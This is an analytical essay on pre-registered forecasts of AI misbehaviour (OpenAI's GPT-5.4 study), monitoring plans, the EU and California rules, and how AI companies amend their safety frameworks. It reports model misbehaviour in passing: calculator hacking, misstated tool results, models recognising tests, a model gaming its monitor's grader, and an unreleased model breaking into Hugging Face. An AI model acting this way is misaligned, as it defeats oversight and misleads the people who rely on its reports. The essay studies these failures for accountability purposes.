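| Replies searched | Share of cases noticed | Expected cases needed | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
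| 700,000 | All | 20 | 2.9 |
| 70,000 | All | 20 | 29 |
| 700,000 | Half | 40 | 5.7 |
| 70,000 | Half | 40 | 57 |

Nineteen of the 20 listed behaviours occurred more often in GPT-5.4's real use than the threshold of 2.9 times per 100,000 replies, so the full sample is large enough to be informative. With a tenth of the sample, the search could miss a new behaviour as common as half of those on the list. In the last row, it could miss one almost as common as harassment. The assumed number of new behaviours matters much less, since allowing for 20 kinds instead of ten would raise the threshold only from 2.9 to 3.0.

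The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the researchers had predicted. But their conclusion requires perfect recall, which means the search must find every new behaviour with at least ten cases. The last two rows of the table relax this requirement only slightly, by allowing the search to miss individual cases at random. The search could also miss a whole kind of behaviour, however large the sample, for example if the model doing the searching doesn't classify it as misbehaviour.

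The evidence for perfect recall is a single success. When the researchers ran the search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which they say was the only significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied. They already knew about the behaviour, and it was very common in GPT-5.1. They call the result "limited positive evidence". A search that found only a third of new behaviours would still pass this test a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of new behaviours, the search would have to find 29 out of 29. Researchers could plant that many faults to test it. Others have planted faults in auditing games, and AI agents missed many of them.

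GPT-5.4's results give another reason for caution, because they suggest that an unrealistic simulation can hide a new behaviour as well as distort the rate of a known one. If calculator hacking had been new in that model, the search before release could easily have missed it. The simulation put its rate at 1.7 per 100,000. In 200,000 simulated conversations, roughly the number sampled from GPT-5.2, that rate would produce three or four cases, too few for the ten-case rule. After release, at 35.2 per 100,000, the 700,000 real conversations would have contained about 246 cases.

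Even if the search works perfectly, a behaviour just below the threshold could occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion replies. The hypothesis was also limited to misalignment, so a harmless oddity such as GPT-5.4's growing tendency to mention goblins would not count against it. Anything that began after the two weeks of measurement would not count either.

### Three versions of the registration

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March, revised them on 20 April and corrected the analysis after seeing the results. They published the outcome for each version:

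| | 6 March | 20 April | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the team seen the outcomes? | No | No | Yes |
| Better than no change | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| p-value | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Better than difficult prompts | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| p-value | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

The first version is the strongest commitment because the researchers filed it before any of the conversations it concerned took place. They say they filed it before GPT-5.4's release, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported a 5 March release, and the study's measurement dates imply the same day. The discrepancy hardly affects the test, since the measurement period began six days after the filing. Neither comparison in this version was statistically significant.

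By 20 April the researchers had made the simulation more realistic, which changed the forecasts. They kept the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses, scoring rule and statistical tests. The measurement period had ended on 26 March, but they report that none of them looked at the outcomes until 21 April. A registry can prove when they filed the new forecasts, but not what they had seen. People had also been using GPT-5.4 for more than six weeks by then, so complaints or colleagues' impressions could have influenced the changes even if nobody opened the data.

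If the researchers did what they describe, the April version is a fair test of whether the improved method can predict numbers they had not seen. But OpenAI had already released the model, so it could not have used these forecasts to decide whether to release it. The March forecasts are the relevant ones for judging that decision, even though the April ones provide most of the study's main results.

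After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, one of them in the software that calculated the estimates from difficult prompts. Correcting it improved those estimates and reduced the simulation's lead from eight categories to six. The researchers state that the remaining result (p = 0.047) should not count as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the data. A reader can treat it as a promising finding to test on another model.

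The other mistake was a mistyped number. The registration listed a rate of 74 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 presenting false information as true, but the correct rate was 267.7. The error made the assumption of no change appear to predict very poorly in this category. Correcting it turned the simulation's biggest win over that assumption into its biggest loss, and accounts for the whole change in the average between the second and third versions. The primary hypothesis would have failed even without the correction, with a p-value of 0.20.

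Both corrections made the researchers' own method look worse, so disclosing them makes the account more believable. The registration preserved the wrong numbers, so readers can see how much the corrections mattered. But an outsider could not have found the mistyped rate from the registration alone, because finding it required access to OpenAI's data.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, gives a rosier impression than the paper. It describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered without mentioning the revision, and it gives the comparison for large changes but not the failure of the primary hypothesis. The paper reports both the revision and the failure, so this isn't concealment. In medicine, though, a summary that left out the primary result would be a common reason to check the registry.

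### Excluded conversations and self-grading

The forecasts cover only some of GPT-5.4's use. The researchers excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, employees' conversations and the coding tool Codex. The study therefore doesn't cover a lawyer who uploads a contract or a programmer whose agent edits files for an hour. The third hypothesis could therefore hold for the sampled chats while a new behaviour spread among coding agents.

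Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the researchers want to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 of its employees' Codex tasks, OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. This second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, along with read-only access to network services.

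Another model then judged which of two continuations of each task was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of this extra information. This is a good result, but the researchers had tuned the simulation against this judge, and a different judge might identify the real continuation more often.

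OpenAI's staff also selected the conversations, wrote the grader's instructions, ran the grader (an OpenAI model) and calculated the scores. An accurate forecast doesn't rule out a poor grader, because the same errors affect both sides of the comparison. If the grader missed half of all harassment in both simulated and real conversations, a forecast of 30 would match a measured rate of 30 while the true rate was 60. To detect this, someone would have to check a sample of the grader's decisions independently.

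Outsiders can make rough forecasts from public data. The researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 shared with their users' consent. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside group could register such forecasts before a release, but it would depend on OpenAI to publish the real rates.

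### Why a forecast commits a developer

When they announced the study, Williams and colleagues wrote that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". A developer that sets a threshold commits to act above a certain level but doesn't disclose what level it expects. The developer of the chat assistant could set its harassment threshold at 74 while privately expecting 70. A forecast puts that expectation on record. If the rate later rises, the developer can't easily claim that it had expected this all along, and others can check any claim that it was surprised.

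The scoring rule also discourages dishonest forecasts. Before release, a developer might want to publish a low number to reassure people, or a high one so that the real rate looks good later. Under the rule in this study, a developer gets the best expected score by publishing the rate it actually believes. If it expects 60 cases of harassment per 100,000, it should expect to lose about 12 points by publishing 30 and about 18 by publishing 120. This deters dishonesty only if someone scores the forecasts and the developer cares about the result, and it may not care if a low forecast attracts more customers than a bad score drives away.

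Vague forecasts are hard to score. In the system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI judged the release "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". In the following weeks, misstated tool results and calculator hacking were both about three times as common as with GPT-5.2, and extremist content was about five times as common, though still rare. OpenAI had not defined "very significant", so it is unclear whether these increases contradict the forecast.

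The card contained numbers for 11 content categories, in effect a public forecast on the day of release. It put sexual content at about 47 per 100,000 replies, while the registered April forecast was 92.1 and the measured rate was 110.2. But the card and the later study also give different rates for GPT-5.2, 59.5 and 88.7 respectively, so part of the gap must come from how OpenAI sampled or graded the conversations. For a forecast to be checkable, the developer has to keep the measurement method fixed as well as the predicted number.

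OpenAI has continued to use simulation. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories on internal coding tasks. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 such tasks with GPT-6 Astra and reports that the model received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as another model, Sol. Results like these can inform a release decision, but outsiders can only check their accuracy if OpenAI also publishes what happened afterwards.

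The GPT-5.4 registration fixed the behaviours, metric, sample and schedule, but did not specify what OpenAI would do if a forecast proved wrong, or who would do it. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would have investigated further if the pre-release estimates had shown "more substantial deterioration", but gave no numerical threshold.

A monitoring plan could fill this gap with a single rule for all behaviours, such as requiring the head of safety to investigate whenever a measured rate is more than twice its forecast. With the April forecasts, this rule would have required investigations in five of the 20 categories: emotional reliance, extremism, calculator hacking, presenting false information as true, and claiming real-world experiences. It would not have required one for misstated tool results, which tripled as predicted. The plan also needs an absolute limit on rates to catch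 harmful changes that the developer expects.

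## Accountability: what a fixed plan lets outsiders check

Nobody required OpenAI to register its forecasts for GPT-5.4, and nobody could have punished it for getting them wrong. A developer is accountable in a stronger sense if somebody outside the company can demand an explanation of what it did, judge the explanation and impose a consequence. The argument that a fixed monitoring plan contributes to this has four premises and a conclusion:

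1. A developer gains when monitoring produces findings that favour it.
2. If it chooses its metrics after seeing the data, this interest can shape what it reports.
3. A plan recorded in advance makes such choices visible.
4. Somebody outside the company can act on what is then visible.
5. So a fixed plan makes the developer more accountable.

### The developer's interest and its late choices

Developers like good news, but their interests are mixed. A company that overlooks a fault may later lose money through lawsuits and lost customers. Another may profit from an alarming result, since a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful. OpenAI's researchers disclosed two mistakes whose correction made their own method look worse. The first premise still holds, because it requires only that a developer prefers some findings to others. Outsiders can't tell which companies resist the temptation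 to favor the findings they prefer.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for the developers of the most capable models, recommends that the executive who monitors risk management should not also be responsible for research or product development. This separation is meant to reduce the executive's conflict of interest, although the executive still works for the company.

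The chat assistant illustrates the second premise. Suppose harassment has risen from 60 to 80 cases per 100,000 replies, and a count of 74 or more should trigger an investigation. One random sample of 100,000 replies has a 24% chance of containing fewer than 74 cases. If the safety team draws four such samples and decides afterwards which to report, the chance that at least one contains fewer than 74 is 66%.

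A late choice can also be an improvement, for instance when staff notice that the grader counts quoted insults as real ones. But someone who sees only the final metric can't tell an improvement from a convenient choice.

The developer of an AI assistant can't release all the data, because the data are people's private conversations. Full release would solve this problem without a plan, since outsiders could then apply any metric they liked. A recorded plan is a partial substitute.

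### Private plans and vague plans

A plan that a developer keeps private may help its staff stay disciplined, but outsiders can't use it to check what the developer does. The developer could raise a threshold from 74 to 94 and claim that it had always been 94.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since people who want to misuse the assistant could learn from the plan what the developer doesn't measure. A developer can keep the plan confidential and still prove later that the plan hasn't changed. To do this, the developer runs the document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string on a dated public site. When the developer releases the plan a year later, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match. Even a small edit, such as changing 74 to 94, would produce a different string. However, the developer could publish strings for ten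 different plans and later release whichever suited it, so a registry would have to accept only one plan per system.

A public plan can be useless too if nothing would count as breaking it. Compare three ways to word a commitment:

| Wording | What an outsider could show to be a breach |
|---|---|
| "We monitor harassment and respond appropriately" | Nothing |
| "We measure harassment weekly and investigate significant rises" | A missed week |
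| "We grade 100,000 random replies every Monday and open an investigation within 48 hours if 74 or more are harassing" | A missed week, a smaller sample, or a count of 74 without an investigation |

Even the third wording depends on the developer reporting the count honestly. If the developer reports 68, an outsider needs access to the replies and the grader to check whether the true figure was 80. The code of practice offers a useful precedent in its rules for tests before release, which require developers to give the Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if it asks. Five samples are too few to confirm a rate, but the office can use them to see what the grader counts.

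### Choosing an easy metric in advance

Pre-commitment prevents a developer from fitting its plan to data it hasn't seen, but the developer can still use what it already knows, which may include years of results from earlier models. For example, the assistant's developer could set its harassment threshold at 120 instead of 74. Even if harassment doubled from 60 to 120, the count would then trigger an investigation only about every other week on average. The developer could follow this plan exactly and later cite its compliance as a defence.

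Defenders of fixed plans can reply that a threshold that is easy to meet is at least on record, so critics can do the same calculation and object before any results arrive. This is an advantage over a threshold chosen afterwards, but only if somebody competent reads the plan. Letting a regulator or an independent body choose some of the metrics is a stronger remedy.

Goodhart's law applies no matter who chooses the metric, because the developer must know a metric to be bound by it and can then optimize for it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, for example if the developer trains its next model with the same grader it uses for monitoring.

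### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel emissions are the hardest case for supporters of fixed tests. In the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate that each model meets limits on pollutants, including nitrogen oxides. Technicians put a car on rollers in a laboratory and drive it through a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during the test, but on the road it switched to a mode that let out far more nitrogen oxides. Cars with this software passed from the 2009 model year onwards.

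Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit, so the roads and instruments could not easily explain the Volkswagens' results. The Council had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe, and the researchers hadn't been looking for cheating.

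Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars that December to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found little improvement. State and federal regulators then refused to certify the 2016 diesel models until the company explained itself. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to using a "defeat device", the legal term for equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to US criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

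The case is strong evidence against relying on a fixed test alone. The published speeds and laboratory conditions made the test easy to recognise, and years of passing results gave regulators no information about air quality. Only a measurement that nobody had prescribed exposed the problem.

But that measurement showed a violation only because the rules were fixed. The limit let the researchers report that a Jetta emitted up to 35 times what its certificate implied, rather than just that it emitted more than a BMW, and the ban on defeat devices made the cause illegal. The EU's ban on defeat devices was looser because it had an exception for protecting the engine from damage. Several carmakers used this to defend software that reduced emission controls in cool weather, and the EU's Court of Justice did not narrow the exception until December 2020.

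In response, regulators kept fixed limits but added a test on public roads, where traffic, weather and hills vary. New types of car in the EU have had to pass it since September 2017. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Carmakers know the limit in advance but not the exact conditions of the test.

A monitoring plan could work the same way. Suppose the assistant's developer publishes its threshold and uses its own grader, while an outside auditor runs a secret second grader on a separate 100,000 replies. To protect privacy, the auditor could run it on the developer's computers and take away only the total. If both counts start at 60, and the developer's falls to 30 while the auditor's stays at 60, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap of 30 is more than three times its standard deviation of about 9.5. The auditor would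 have good reason to suspect that the model had learned to satisfy the developer's grader.

An AI system can also cheat on a test without its developer intending it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, whereas GPT-5.2 could already tell tests from real conversations when asked. Measuring the system in real use avoids most of this problem, but the developer usually owns the measurement tools.

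### Who can act on a broken plan

Volkswagen confessed when regulators threatened to keep its new cars off the market, 16 months after the researchers had published their measurements. Publication alone had achieved little before that threat. The fourth premise therefore depends on what powers outsiders have.

Those powers have grown in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to make the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve data. It can impose fines, and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company defies certain orders. It must publish its decisions on violations,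 including any penalties.

However, the AI Office enforces the law, not a company's promises. If the assistant's developer published a threshold of 74 and ignored a count of 80, it would not necessarily violate the AI Act. The amendment does let a company under investigation offer commitments, which the office can make legally binding, with fines for breaking them. A detailed monitoring plan could become enforceable this way, but only after the office had grounds to suspect an infringement.

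In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a misleading public promise as consumer deception. This gives a published plan some force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove the number 74. Regulators can avoid that incentive by requiring specific plans from every company, so that one committing to a number takes on no more legal risk than its competitors.

### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

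The AI Act requires a monitoring plan for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or serves as a safety component in a medical device. An ordinary chat assistant doesn't automatically count as high-risk.

The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider (broadly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the risks. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for regulators and need not publish.

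The article specifies no metric, sample size or threshold. It originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, with a list of elements to include in every plan. The amendment removed this power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

In the amendment's preamble, the European Parliament and Council call the template voluntary and argue that providers can now tailor monitoring to their own organisation. A bank and a maker of insulin pumps need different metrics, but a binding template could have required both to state a threshold and an action while letting each choose the numbers. Without one, two companies selling similar hiring software may write plans that no regulator can compare.

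Summaries of the Act differ on when this duty begins. The amending regulation gives the following dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, which still covers Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template |
| 2 December 2027 | Main requirements start for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring |
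| 2 August 2028 | Main requirements start for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for use by public authorities |

The confusion arises because the amendment delayed the rules in Chapter III that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 72 on monitoring. Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026. But under it, providers must check compliance with requirements that don't apply yet, and the monitoring plan is part of the documentation those requirements call for. The duty can therefore have little practical effect before December 2027 for hiring software or August 2028 for medical devices.

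Many systems will stay exempt for longer, because the high-risk rules don't apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date until its design changes significantly. A company that first sells its hiring software on 1 December 2027 could keep selling the same design without a monitoring plan, unless the software is meant for public authorities. Frequent updates might end the exemption quickly, depending on which changes regulators consider significant.

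### Spain's prescribed indicators

A non-binding guideline from Spain's agency for supervising AI (AESIA, 2025) is much more specific than Article 72. It describes minimum indicators in four groups: the AI system itself, its infrastructure, what users do with it, and security. The provider uses its earlier risk assessment to select the most important indicators. Software records these and alerts staff when one leaves a preset range.

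In the guideline's invented example, a company uses AI to help decide which staff to promote. After a few months, the ethnic mix of the employees in the input data differs markedly from the historical average, and the system sends an alert. Staff investigate and find that the AI is less likely to recommend people of a certain ethnicity or gender than others with similar qualifications. They correct the system, keep monitoring it and document what happened.

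With a prescribed indicator, a company that would rather not look for discrimination still has to collect relevant data, and a regulator can ask why nobody responded to an alert. But the indicator in this example tracks who is being assessed, not who gets promoted. If the AI had discriminated from the first day and the mix of employees had stayed the same, the indicator would never have triggered an alert. A provider that also compared promotion rates between groups could have found the bias directly.

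### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The code of practice covers the model underneath a product such as a chat assistant, if the model is capable enough to pose "systemic" risks. These include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The code usually wouldn't cover the assistant's harassment rate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may comply with the AI Act by other means. Meta declined to sign the code.

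Signatories must monitor their models after release, but the code leaves the method largely to them. It gives 11 examples to consider, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and watching public forums for patterns of use. Several of these can reveal failures that nobody listed in advance. The code sets no minimum sample or schedule for any of them, so an outsider would struggle to show that a signatory had done too little.

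The code is stricter about what developers must write down before release. For each main risk, they must define measurable levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also explain why they consider the risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update their report to the AI Office. This is a form of pre-commitment, because a developer that wrote "no model can do this without expert help" must update its report if a user proves that claim wrong. But developers choose the conditions themselves, and the code requires the update only within "a reasonable amount of time".

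A developer must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. As in European drug safety, these deadlines apply whether or not anyone predicted how the harm would occur.

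Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. This protects the kind of unplanned measurement that caught Volkswagen. But evaluators don't get access to users' conversations, so they can devise their own tests but can't measure what happens in real use.

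The AI Office receives each developer's report almost in full. The public gets only a summary, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary. The code therefore makes developers accountable mainly to the AI Office, which could not request information or demand access to models before August 2026. Journalists and users will depend on how actively the office uses those powers.

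### How common monitoring plans are

The best available count is still the one Dolin and colleagues cite, in which 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a monitoring plan. Some of the other 91% may be monitored under plans that companies haven't disclosed, and some of the 9% may have plans that lack a threshold or an action.

Later research on these devices supports the first of these cautions, although it measures disclosure and harm rather than plans. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined all the AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Most of the public summaries and related publications didn't state how or when the device was studied, and only 6.1% of devices had information on safety risks. Companies that omit such basic facts may well omit their monitoring plans too.

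In the same study, 5.2% of devices had reports of adverse events after release, and 5.8% were recalled. At least some recalled devices therefore had no reported adverse event. Companies may have caught the faults before they hurt anyone, or the harm may have gone unreported. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI, which could mean that AI devices are safer or that their errors are harder to notice.

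A hospital can't learn from the FDA's public database of adverse events whether an AI device works less well for its own patients. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the database's reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 to 2023 and found much of the information missing, inaccurate or vague. The reports contained nothing about the size or representativeness of the data used to train and validate the models, which the study describes as among the most important risks.

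The evidence is less precise for general-purpose AI. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reports that several companies had not released any safety framework and that many of the documents published with new models included no safety evaluations. It would be more useful to count how many developers have published a plan with a metric, a threshold and an action, and how many of them have then published the results.

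## Amending a plan without losing accountability

A developer will eventually want to change some of its metrics and thresholds, however carefully it chose them. An amendment is a recorded change to a plan already in force. It covers changes that nobody described in advance, unlike the changes in a device maker's predetermined change control plan.

Suppose the chat assistant's weekly harassment count reaches 80, above the threshold of 74. Staff read the flagged replies and find that 20 only quote insults, for instance while helping a bullied pupil report what a classmate wrote. They reword the grader's instructions so quotations no longer count, and the total falls to 60.

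The staff can correct the metric and still keep their commitment if they finish the investigation and apply the new wording from the following Monday. If they cancel the investigation, they are using the amendment to overturn a result they had already seen.

### Four conditions for an amendment

A developer could promise to date and explain every amendment, to make it before seeing the results it affects, to have someone independent review it, and to keep measuring the old metric alongside the new one. Each promise is sensible, but following it literally would do harm in some cases.

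Recording the date and reason for each amendment is easy, but a reason like "improved accuracy" could justify almost any change. Applying the old and new rules to the past year's data and publishing how many alarms differ would be more informative. If the old wording produced six alarms and the new wording produces two, readers can ask about the other four. Publishing the full reason immediately is a mistake when it would help attackers, for example by revealing a phrasing that gets weapon instructions past the filters. In that case, the developer can publish the date and a hash of its explanation immediately, then publish the explanation once it has fixed the vulnerability.

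Staff usually find a metric's faults by looking at its results, so a ban on amendments after results are seen would block most of the useful ones. They would never have noticed the quoted insults without the count of 80. The developer should apply the new wording only to data that nobody has examined and keep the old wording for all earlier data. OpenAI's researchers respected this distinction in the GPT-5.4 study. They had corrected an analysis after seeing the data, so they stopped calling its result confirmatory.

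Independent review is hardest to defend in an emergency. If a pharmacist reports on a Saturday that the assistant recommends ten times the safe dose of a children's medicine, and no metric covers that error, nobody should wait for the review committee to meet on Thursday. The developer can withdraw the faulty version without amending the plan, since a plan that requires certain actions rarely forbids additional ones. Staff should also be free to add a metric, lower a threshold or enlarge a sample immediately and have the reviewer check the change afterwards. They would need prior approval only to remove a metric, raise a threshold or shrink a sample.

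Amendments that tighten monitoring can also do damage. A hastily written grader might flag correct answers about drug doses, and the developer might then train the assistant to refuse nurses' questions. An emergency amendment should therefore lapse after, say, 30 days unless the reviewer renews it.

Running the old and new metrics together shows how much of a change in the count comes from the new wording. In a normal week, the old harassment grader marks 60 replies and the new one marks 45. Without an overlap, a real rise of a third would bring the new count to 60 and look like no change. The threshold also has to move, because keeping the old one can weaken the plan. With a normal count of 45, a threshold of 57 keeps the false-alarm risk roughly the same. If harassment then rose by half, a weekly check would catch it 91% of the time with the new threshold, but only 23% of the time with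 the old threshold of 74.

The overlap can be temporary. In one quarter the old grader would mark about 780 replies, enough to estimate the share of quotations to within about three percentage points. If the old grader must stop immediately, for example because its supplier has withdrawn the model, the developer can run the new grader on stored replies that the old one has already marked.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

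AI companies' safety frameworks are the best public record of such amendments. They mostly cover tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those tests trigger, rather than ordinary use, but the companies face the same temptation to change a rule when it becomes inconvenient.

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, including five times since February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an oversight body that also appoints some of the company's directors, but its consultation role does not let it veto changes. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

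The changes recorded in the log move steadily away from fixed tests. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each danger threshold. It explained that predefined tests may miss emerging risks and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well.

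On its updates page, Anthropic (2026) admitted at the time that its latest evaluations had been three days late, and listed three other ways it had fallen short of the policy. For example, some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Doubling the interval after missing a deadline invites suspicion, but readers know about the delay only because Anthropic disclosed it. The more serious loss is that outsiders can check a date much more easily than the quality of an argument.

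Timing matters more in two later cases. In May 2025, Anthropic first activated one set of security measures and, in the same month, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those measures had to stop. It argued that the dangers in question didn't depend much on theft by employees. On 10 February 2026, it reported that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult", and two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy.

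The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new one separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all leading competitors have strong safety measures.

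Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds were more ambiguous than the company expected, because its models passed most of the quick biology tests but nobody could show that this made them dangerous. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some planned safeguards, such as security against the most capable state attackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

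These reasons are plausible, and a developer learns most about a threshold as its models approach it. But that is also when it has most to gain from changing the threshold, so these reasons alone don't show whether the change was driven by what the developer learned or by what it stood to gain. The developer could make the motive clearer by applying the old and new versions to the same models and publishing where the decisions differ. The change log for this revision, the largest so far, has only two sentences and a link.

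Anthropic has since amended its threshold for automated research twice more. In April it described the changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some were substantive. In July it specified that the threshold would not be crossed if overall AI progress held steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

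In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI sees value in the new risk reports and published safety goals but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That is a fair defence of admitting the change, but it doesn't show that the old promises were impossible to keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped design such policies originally, says one of their purposes was to force developers to work urgently on safeguards. A threshold creates less urgency if staff expect the company to revise it when they fall behind.

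### How OpenAI changed its framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into categories and sets levels that trigger safeguards. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion as a category and added self-replication and the concealment of capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the update aims to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most, strengthen the requirements for reducing them and give clearer guidance.

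Some of OpenAI's changes loosened its commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high-risk" model with adequate safeguards, and even a "critical-risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's later policy also ties some commitments to competitors. These ties make both companies harder to hold to account, because outsiders must judge how dangerous or careful a company's rivals are before they can tell whether it has kept its commitments.

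In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable threats. Adding two categories doesn't answer this objection, since an unforeseen failure would still fall outside the longer list.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the existing rules, which mostly dated from 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the stricter measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. It had paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

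Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, met the existing framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI applied its existing rules without waiting for new ones, as a developer should while it amends a plan.

It is less clear who reviews the amended plan. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Even an intact internal team would not be independent of the company. A published plan could at least name the reviewer, so that outsiders would know if the position disappeared.

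### California's rule, and the loophole objection

California turned part of this practice into law with SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Of these, only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they materially modify the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

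A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, according to another law firm, ZwillGen. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) notes that violations can bring civil penalties. These rules give a voluntary promise some legal weight, since a developer that quietly ignores its framework now risks civil penalties as well as bad publicity.

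The rule on modifications ensures that each change has a date and a reason, which are the easiest of the four conditions to meet. It doesn't require the developer to wait for independent approval or to run the old monitoring rule alongside the new one. A developer could weaken a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its justification four weeks later. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary assistant's harassment threshold.

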